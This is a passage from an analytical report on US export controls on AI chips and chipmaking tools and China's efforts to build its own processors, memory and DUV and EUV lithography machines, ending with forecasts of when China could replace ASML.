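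They call the public trade data "infallible", which is too strong. An average price doesn't show which machines were shipped, ordinary servers with a lot of memory can also be expensive, and some of the AI servers may have held licensed H200s. These problems could make the calculation overstate smuggling, but it is at least as likely to understate it, because servers that smugglers declare as something else aren't counted in the category. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source is re-export from the United States, which this calculation may miss.

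By one estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China in total. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate rests partly on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it. If all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved in six months had been delivered, China would have received about as many advanced chips under those licences as had been smuggled in, by this estimate, over all years.

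Company filings are of limited use for tracing chips, because a customer's billing address can differ from the delivery address. According to Nvidia's annual report for its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but under 2% of shipments went there. The report does not show where the chips went after the first delivery.

In one notable case, smugglers also obtained unfinished chips. The think tank CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for an intermediary and that the dies ended up with Huawei. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November 2026 rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

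### Computing power rented abroad

Rented compute is the hardest route to measure because the chips stay legally in another country and their use leaves no customs record. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, for example, that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta, which was legal at the time. The chips' combined score of roughly 92 million is nearly eight times the threshold in the new rule.

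No published total of the American chips that Chinese companies use outside China deserves much confidence. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues exclude rented chips from their trade figure and point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

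The reaction to the November rule suggests the business was large. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks suspended loans, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Some of this may be temporary caution while lawyers read the rule.

### What the allies stand to lose

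The MATCH Act has revived the dispute that divided CoCom over applying American law in allied countries. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation. A European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

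*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. According to a Taiwanese report, JPMorgan expects the restrictions to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. If China would otherwise still account for a fifth of sales that year, this forecast implies that ASML would keep about half of its Chinese business. ASML could survive that loss, but it would be harder for a smaller supplier with more of its sales in China, such as Tokyo Electron, which made over 40% of its sales there in the year to March 2024.

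South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China and need American tools to keep those plants running. At the end of 2025, the US replaced their standing permission to import the tools with yearly licences. This gives Washington leverage over both firms, which are also two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. But refusing the licences would damage the allied companies that the US depends on to keep that memory out of China.

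### Minerals and bargaining

China can retaliate with chokepoints of its own. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, and began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American rule on memory, it banned their export to the United States. It added controls on rare earths in April 2025, which soon interrupted car production in several countries because electric motors need rare-earth magnets. BIS extended its blacklist that September, and Beijing announced much broader controls within two weeks. Both governments suspended these measures in the truce.

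The Soviet Union had no comparable hold over Western industry. Beijing's hold explains some of the reversals. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the decision on the H20 was part of a deal over magnets. Mines and refineries outside China could weaken that hold, but they take years to build.

The Netherlands has already faced this pressure. In September 2025 its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

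When a government trades away a control, the other side learns that the control is negotiable. A licence that brings the Treasury 25% of the revenue has the same effect. But BIS issued the November 2026 rule days before Trump met Xi Jinping, so the administration did not always put a good meeting ahead of new controls.

### Two accounts of the same record

Supporters of the controls think the policy is sound but has been enforced late and only in part. They say the H800 and the H20 got through because the thresholds were badly drawn, Chinese firms could stockpile memory because the US gave months of warning, and the smuggling shows how much those firms still want Nvidia's chips. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, argues that keeping advanced chipmaking tools out of China is necessary to hold back its chip industry. The smuggling is good evidence that Chinese alternatives were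 not yet good or plentiful enough, because buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could get equivalent chips at home.

Critics argue that each rule pushes Chinese firms to replace another supplier. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says that limiting sales will only make Chinese toolmakers build their own machines faster. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Both men's companies had sales to lose, but the restrictions do help Chinese toolmakers. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior domestic machine, and without customers the domestic maker cannot find its machine's faults.

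The H200 licences provide a partial test of these accounts. Although the H200 was far better than the H20, Beijing rationed imports and steered most of the chips abroad. This suggests that it had already decided to build up its own suppliers and that renewed sales would not change its mind, which weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent and slow its chipmakers. The earlier controls may still have contributed to that decision, since by 2026 Beijing had seen Washington block, permit and tax the same company's chips within a single year.

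## China's own chips and chipmaking machines

Beijing has steered buyers away from Nvidia, which makes Chinese AI firms dependent on what domestic suppliers can make. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that produce both, and China has got much further with some of these than with others. The table shows where each stands on the four dates that people use to judge a chokepoint.

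| Product | Obtained from abroad | Working copy | Volume production | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class processors | Yes, from TSMC | By 2022 | Since about 2023, on imported machines | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, legally until December 2024 | Samples reported in 2025 | Not shown | No |
| Etching and deposition machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | On some steps |
| Immersion DUV machines | Yes, and ASML still sells some models | On test since 2025 | No, about five machines in 2026 | No |
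| EUV machines | Parts only | No, the prototype makes light but no chips | No | No |

The best evidence is on the processors, which two laboratories have cut open and measured. Most public information about the lithography machines comes from unnamed sources or from firms with a commercial interest.

### How SMIC prints dense chips without EUV

SMIC has made three generations of 7 nm-class chips, which it labels N+1, N+2 and N+3. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor and the first known N+3 chip, for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026).

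An immersion machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure, but the silicon ridges that form the Kirin's transistors are about 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart. The fab coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the spacing falls to 64 nm. Repeating these steps reduces it to 32 nm. SMIC appears to make the chip's finest wiring, with lines 32.5 nm apart, in a similar way.

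Most of the extra work in this method is deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strong. But the fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines into useful lengths, and a cut that lands 16 nm out of place is halfway between the line it was meant for and the next one. Each extra exposure also takes up time on a lithography machine, so a fab with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers, and every added step spoils a few more chips.

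SMIC gets good density for this effort. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre in N+3, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. Some trade outlets claimed more. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) credited SMIC with a 5 nm-class process, citing a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an extension of 7 nm that is much less dense than commercial 5 nm. By Ahmad and Wagner's figures, N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5. Their article also advertises SemiAnalysis's new teardown laboratory, which competes with TechInsights, so the two firms had no reason to support each other's findings.

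The chip's performance is less impressive than its density. The Kirin performs about as well as Android flagship phones from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Ahmad and Wagner blame both SMIC's process and Huawei's core designs. Energy use matters more in a data centre with thousands of chips than in a phone that people charge every night.

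SMIC publishes no yields, and a teardown cannot show how many chips the fab threw away. According to Tom's Hardware, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" with N+3 because its wiring is so fine.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's N5 with one more generation of immersion DUV, though it would take longer and cost more than the last step did. After that, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic. It promises 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting the transistors in every layer. By the same count, an AMD chip due in 2026 has about 460 million. Kuo (2026), in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*, reports that Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, said such packaging could not fully replace EUV. Zeiss has an interest in saying so, but the AMD comparison supports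 its claim, since the leaders can stack their denser chips too.

Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. If so, sanctions on SMIC alone will achieve less than they used to.

### How many AI chips this yields

Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips on N+2, which are much harder to make than phone chips because they are much larger. The Kirin 9030 phone chip covers about 140 square millimetres, while a processor die for the Ascend 910B covers about 665. If flaws fall at random and 80% of Kirin-sized chips work, about 35% of the Ascend dies will.

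The Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people, that the yield on Huawei's Ascend chips had risen from 20% to about 40% in a year. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 Ascend dies, so a 40% yield gives about 32 good ones. That is enough for 16 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At a 40% yield, that would take a little over 3,000 wafers a month, while a large fab processes tens of thousands. Some chips also fail in packaging, and Huawei's phones need the same production lines. Even so, if the 40% figure is about right, processor dies should not be the tightest limit on production.

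Official American estimates have been lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Sales figures would not show how many of Huawei's chips SMIC made, because Huawei also had the two million or more dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, enough for about a million 910Cs.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. To make it, a manufacturer grinds ordinary memory chips thin, drills thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and bonds eight or more into a stack. One bad bond can ruin the stack. If each of eight bonds succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of the stacks work, but if each succeeds 95% of the time, only 66% do.

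CXMT, China's leading memory maker, makes ordinary memory chips competently. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of the Huawei phones they opened and judged it roughly equal to the 1z generation. Huawei was still using Korean memory in other phones in the same range, which had Samsung chips of the next generation, made in volume since 2022. Since 2020 American rules have required Samsung to get a licence before selling Huawei any chips made with American technology, and the teardown does not show how Huawei got these.

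According to press reports in late 2025, CXMT was sending samples of HBM3, a type of stacked memory, to customers including Huawei. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT is at least four years behind in this product if its volume production started in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that would supply about 250,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, less than half of the company's reported plan. Stockpiled Korean memory could cover the difference until it runs out.

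Huawei has also designed its own high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025 it announced that the first version, for a 2026 chip, would move 1.6 terabytes a second, a third as fast as the memory on Nvidia's H200, and that a faster version would follow within the year. These are the company's specifications for planned products, and they don't include the memory's manufacturer or production volume.

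### Etching, deposition and the domestic share

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground quickly in most steps other than lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports figures from China's semiconductor industry association. Domestic machines made up 35% of what Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target. The share was over 40% in both etching and thin-film deposition, and 25% in measuring equipment. In lithography it was 18%, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging.

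Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had sales of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in the whole of 2020. Its 2025 figures imply about $5 billion for the full year, while the American firm KLA had sales of more than $12 billion, so Tom's Hardware appears to be wrong in ranking Naura fifth in the world, ahead of KLA. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with links to Huawei, showed about 30 new tools at a single trade fair in March 2025.

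Since the end of 2025, the government has required Chinese chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The rule gives Chinese toolmakers production experience they could not get while their customers preferred American machines. Because some purchases are now compulsory, a rising domestic share of equipment purchases is no longer good evidence that Chinese machines are competitive.

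In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software firm Empyrean jointly called China's chipmaking-tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", a harsher judgment than its sales figures suggest. They wanted the state to merge firms and stood to gain from more state support, but insiders rarely describe their own companies that way.

### A Chinese immersion machine

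Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state's main lithography company, announced an immersion lithography machine for 28 nm chips in 2023. No fab has put it to use, according to Tom's Hardware, and state media deleted a report of its success. SMEE's best machine on sale in 2025 was a dry lithography machine for 90 nm chips. In December 2025 the company won a government contract for a machine that aligns each layer to within 15 nm, nearly half the distance between the finest wires in the Kirin 9030.

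The next attempt came from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up tied to SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine and compared the design with an ASML model from 2008. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two unnamed people as saying that a state-backed Shanghai company had started manufacturing DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day Reuters, citing one unnamed source, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, adds that Aishengna had taken over teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in company records, which supports the link between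 them.

Press accounts differ on whether any fab has the machines. The Information expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in the year, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Neither the company nor its customers have confirmed the reports. All the accounts agree that the machines still need testing on production lines, and Reuters' source considered them far from matching ASML's.

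Five machines are under 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML supplies in a typical year, and 20 would be 15%, so "mass production" overstates the output. It is also unclear how well the machines work, because Aishengna has not published how many wafers they process an hour or how accurately they align layers. A current ASML immersion machine can process 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nm. Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with several, but only if its alignment is good enough.

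Building a lithography machine is not enough to sell it. Even *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, which had every reason to celebrate, reported engineers' warnings that fabs need years to bring a new machine onto a production line without ruining yields. Nikon has decades of experience and sells immersion machines that some engineers consider as good as ASML's, yet it has only a tiny share of the market. A Chinese machine will have buyers because Beijing can order fabs to use it, but that cannot improve their yields.

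Foreign parts are another weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays are limiting production to five machines in 2026. The light-sensitive coating is foreign too, since Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. In November SMEE claimed that over 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer production were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production. DIGITIMES reported the claim without testing it in *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A machine with 90% domestic components still cannot work without the other 10%, and the last parts to be replaced with domestic ones are usually the hardest to make.

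### The EUV prototype

China has no complete EUV machine from abroad. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly worried that the technology had reached China. ASML denied shipping any EUV system or EUV-specific part there, according to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so smuggling one would be much harder than smuggling a server.

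Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported, relying mainly on two unnamed people, that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team built a far larger one to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed a first exposed wafer as something to watch for. By the definition used here, the prototype is not yet a working copy.

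An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, and even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. After eleven reflections, a typical number, about 2% of the light is left (0.7^11). If the mirrors reflected 65%, the wafer would get less than half as much. Zeiss needs months to make each set of mirrors, and Reuters' sources named the lack of comparable optics as the main reason the prototype trails ASML's machines. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state laboratory, got a substitute working in early 2025, but it needs a lot of refinement.

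Light sources get more publicity. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) lists the company's specifications, including output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous running, and notes that the model on display may not have been the one on the product page. The company also claims 90% domestic components. The table compares the source's power with that of others.

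| Light source | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, in commercial machines | about 600 W | In use at customers' fabs |
| ASML, February 2026 | 1,000 W | Company announcement |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | Press report |
| Langdao Silex, October 2026 | over 15 W | Company specification |

IO+'s *ASML's major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%* (2026) attributes ASML's gain to firing the tin drops twice as fast.

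Each part of a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source prints fewer wafers an hour. ASML's current machines print over 200 an hour at about 600 watts. With a 15-watt source, they would print perhaps five to ten. Langdao's laser uses 1,000 watts to produce those 15 watts, an efficiency of 1.5%. A separate team under Lin Nan, a former ASML engineer, has reached 3.42% with another kind of laser, and Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at about 5.5%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because developers can measure power at different points along the light's path.

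Running for 100 hours is a respectable laboratory result, but fabs run their machines all year, and tin debris builds up on the mirrors over that time and dims them. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that he would look for a powerful, reliable source that did not produce too much contamination. He had no doubt that China could build one eventually.

South Korean specialists were more skeptical of Langdao's announcement. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, said such displays may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He compared the source with one from the Korean firm Esol, which makes EUV sources for inspecting chips. Esol has also printed a pattern with one, and nobody took that as a sign that Korea was about to rival ASML. Kim Hyung-joon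 of Seoul National University said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results and attract more money. Low-power sources are useful for inspection, so Langdao may have a real product even if it never prints a chip.

Even with a perfect light source, the Shenzhen team would still have to build most of the machine. The mirrors, the stages that move the wafer and the mask, the vacuum system and the control software all have to work together. The team has avoided some of this work by salvaging components from old ASML machines and using restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources. Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Salvaged parts can be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply of new ones.

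### Keeping the imported machines running

For now, every advanced chip that China makes depends on foreign lithography machines already in its fabs. Low and colleagues cite a count of about 180 DUV machines that China imported from 2021 to 2024. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, puts the number of advanced immersion machines now running in China at about 350. This count also includes machines from before and after those four years, so both counts can be right. Aishengna would need 70 years to replace 350 machines at five a year, and more than 17 years at 20 a year.

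The MATCH Act would stop foreign firms from servicing these machines at five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that this might hurt the companies because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts think the machines would all be unusable within a year without this staff.

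@lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban would help China. While ASML has the service contracts, a fab has good reason to keep Chinese toolmakers away from its machines. If ASML had to leave, Aishengna could take over the servicing, study the machines part by part and collect the data they generate as they run. ASML uses that data, which even the fabs cannot see, to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein also thinks China cannot develop an advanced machine quickly without this help, so Washington has no need to hurry. The author is anonymous, so readers cannot check for a commercial interest, and ASML would certainly prefer this conclusion.

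China is already doing some of the reverse engineering. Reuters reported that about 100 recent graduates in the Chinese programme take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines, and that cameras film their desks and they earn bonuses for success. Old ASML machines also come up for auction in China. A ban would therefore give China less additional access to the hardware than @lithos_graphein suggests. The argument about running data is stronger, because taking a machine apart does not show how it behaves over thousands of wafers.

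The two predictions also concern different periods, so both could come true. Suppose that without ASML's engineers 15% of the machines went out of service each year. After three years 215 of the 350 would be left, and Aishengna's 20 new machines a year would be nowhere near enough to replace the rest. Chinese fabs are already using third-party engineers and grey-market parts, which could slow the decline. They could also move worn machines to simpler work, since a machine that can no longer align layers well enough for 7 nm may still be fine for 28 nm. The ban would probably cut China's output of AI chips first and might strengthen its toolmakers several years later. Whether that would benefit Washington overall depends on how much more the next few years matter than the ones after them.

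China's share of ASML's system sales has kept falling, from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, according to TrendForce.

### Former ASML engineers and state money

Reuters' sources believed that the Shenzhen team could hardly have built its prototype without former ASML staff. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The main targets were recently retired engineers born in China, because they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties to lose. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

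Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, is the best-known recruit. His group at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. ASML has little recourse against people who leave. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing secrets, but the defendant filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing, with government support according to court documents.

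ASML engineers know how to design and assemble the whole machine, but ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, so recruits from ASML would probably help less with optics than with the light source. Reuters' sources did see the largest gap in optics, but they describe only one project, and mirrors might have been the hardest part for any team.

Money is a smaller constraint. China's third national chip fund has $47.5 billion and is shifting towards lithography and design software, and CSIS reads its priorities as an admission that lithography is the industry's weakest point. Aishengna started with 7 billion yuan from two state-owned shareholders. The Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Beijing can pay for many teams at once, which helps while nobody knows which light source will work. Merging Yuliangsheng's and SMEE's people into Aishengna suggests that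 Beijing now thinks immersion DUV needs one large team.

The Soviet chip industry never had recruits like these. But China's lag in processors looks similar to the Soviet one. SMIC was making 7 nm chips about four years after TSMC, and its N+3 process came about five years after TSMC's N6, while Soviet microprocessors of the late 1970s and early 1980s trailed their American models by four to six years. SMIC's output is far larger than the Soviet industry's was, because SMIC could buy the kind of machines that CoCom withheld. China is further behind in chipmaking machines. If Aishengna's machine does match the ASML model of 2008, its delivery in 2026 puts China 18 years behind, a longer lag than the roughly ten years by which Soviet disk drives trailed American ones.

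## Forecasts of when China will replace the controlled machines

Aishengna's immersion machines and the Shenzhen EUV prototype show roughly where China stands. To predict when it can do without ASML, forecasters also have to guess how long a toolmaker takes to go from a first machine to routine production. In a June 2026 forecast for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, Low and colleagues based that guess on ASML's history.

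The forecasts estimate when two kinds of Chinese machine will enter large-scale commercial use. The first is immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and the second is EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or below. Both forecasts are for volume production, not a first working machine.

### Borrowing ASML's timeline

A consortium began commercial work on EUV in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially for 7 nm chips in 2019, and TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020.

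ASML shipped its first immersion DUV machine in 2004. It shipped the NXT:1950i, the first of its main product line, in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015. TSMC began 7 nm production with immersion machines in 2018.

Low and colleagues apply these dates to China in two ways. One starts from the date China began work on a technology and adds the time the whole industry took to get from that stage to commercial use. The other matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from that point.

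| Machine | Method | Interval | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Whole industry | 30 years (first DUV research tool, 1988, to 2018) | 2002, when SMEE was founded | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | Whole industry | 27 years (ASML's first DUV tool, 1991, to 2018) | 2011, SMEE's first tool of that kind | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | Matching machines | 8 years (2007 to 2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
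| Immersion DUV | Matching machines | 11 years (2007 to 2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV | Whole industry | 23 years (1997 to 2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV | Whole industry | 23 years (1997 to 2020) | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| EUV | Matching machines | 12 years (2008 to 2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV | Matching machines | 14 years (2006 to 2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

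From these results they conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong justification. They call the midpoint of each pair of dates a median but give no probabilities for the dates on either side. The range of 2032 to 2038 that James and others quote comes from using two different starting dates, so it doesn't mean that China is unlikely to finish earlier or later.

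The forecast depends heavily on those choices. The earliest DUV date in the table comes from the longer interval. If the 27 years ran from SMEE's founding instead, the result would be 2029, and if the 30 years ran from SMEE's first tool, it would be 2041. Low and colleagues chose their pairing so that each interval starts from the same milestone in both histories, either the start of research or the first tool. But they concede that SMEE started almost from scratch in 2002, while ASML inherited years of work from Philips.

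The DUV intervals may also overstate how long a follower would need. The gap between ASML's machines of 2007 and 2015 was long partly because its customers were working through several generations of chips with larger features and did not yet need 7 nm. Chinese toolmakers can aim for 7 nm directly, and SMIC already knows how to make such chips on ASML's machines.

### If China needs half the time

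The simplest version of the EUV calculation uses only the 13 years between ASML's first shipments in 2006 and commercial production in 2019. If China built an equivalent machine in year Y and needs a fraction k of ASML's time, it reaches commercial production in

Y + 13k.

| Year of equivalent Chinese machine | Same time as ASML | Three-quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2038 | 2035 | 2032 |
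| 2027 | 2040 | 2037 | 2034 |
| 2029 | 2042 | 2039 | 2036 |

The 2025 row may overstate China's progress. ASML's 2006 machines were complete enough to ship, whereas the Shenzhen prototype had printed no working chips when Reuters described it. Still, a two-year error in dating the prototype shifts the forecast by only two years, while halving the development time shifts it by six or seven. To reach commercial production in 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML 13. Halving the development time in the machine-matching method for immersion DUV gives 2029 to 2031.

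The history of other copied technologies gives little support for halving the time. All four countries that followed the United States in building an atomic bomb took longer than it had, although three of them developed the hydrogen bomb faster than it did.

### Reasons to move the dates

Low and colleagues discuss why China might be faster or slower than ASML, but they don't estimate how many years each reason would add or save, and they don't give a final forecast. China's most obvious advantage is that it knows what worked. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before it switched to tin droplets, and a Chinese team can skip that step. It can also hire people who took part. When the engineer Liang Mong Song moved to SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung, he raised the yield of its 14 nm process from 3% to 95% in less than a year. But he was improving a process on machines that already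 worked, which is easier than building the machine.

Money and demand favour China too. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on EUV, according to background notes in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). China's third chip fund is several times larger, though it has to cover much more than lithography. ASML's early customers wanted tens of EUV machines a year, and Chinese fabs might want more than a hundred.

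China's main disadvantage is its suppliers. ASML could buy optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, which already led the world before EUV work began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. James reports that Beijing RSLaser's prototype lithography laser is meant for 90 and 65 nm machines, generations behind the laser that a 28 nm immersion machine needs. The head of Xuzhou B&C, which makes light-sensitive coatings, thinks mass production of China's most important advanced coatings is five years away.

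ASML also had better customers to learn from. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to keep EUV development going, and TSMC's director in charge of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". SMIC has less experience, and its low yields make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer.

AI tools could shorten the engineering. Low and colleagues point out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents such as Claude Code can already help write. They expect later systems to improve simulations, run automated laboratories and learn more from each experiment. But they expect physical experiments to remain the bottleneck for much of the work, and they call the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty.

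The effect of AI on this timeline is very uncertain because it depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. As a rough calculation, if AI made half of the work five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, ASML's 13 years would shrink to 7.8, and commercial production would move from 2038 to about 2033. If AI sped up only a fifth of the work by the same factor, the 13 years would become 10.9 and the date about 2036. Speeding up half of the work could halve the total only if that half took no time. ASML can use the same tools, so a faster Chinese programme would not necessarily narrow the gap with ASML's newest machines.

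### What other forecasters were asked

Other published forecasts range from 2027 to the 2040s, partly because they are about different events. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed seven industry experts in 2021 for a study of chipmaking equipment. It asked when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which one expert could take to mean exporting older machines and another to mean matching ASML. The survey is more useful on what is holding China back. The experts rated skilled people the most important bottleneck, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to examine combined.

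The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from the public, defined its events much more carefully. In late 2024 it asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce EUV machines able to process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, not counting machines used only for research or demonstration. The crowd put the chance at 45%. The initiative did not score the answers, so forecasters had less reason to be careful.

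In August 2025, 27 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median answer of November 2027 to *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). The wording of this question is looser. It depends on the phrase "fully functional", and Low and colleagues note that a single prototype might satisfy it. In *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, Metaculus users put the chance of such a process by the end of 2032 at 87%. They put the chance of a Chinese firm marketing an EUV machine by the same date at 90%.

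The last two numbers are oddly close. If the same people had given both, they would have to believe that a Chinese EUV machine, once on the market, would almost certainly be in volume production by the same deadline. ASML took 13 years to go from first shipments to volume production. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the closeness. The title of the volume-production question also does not require the machines to be Chinese, so some forecasters may have been betting that ASML would be allowed to sell to China again.

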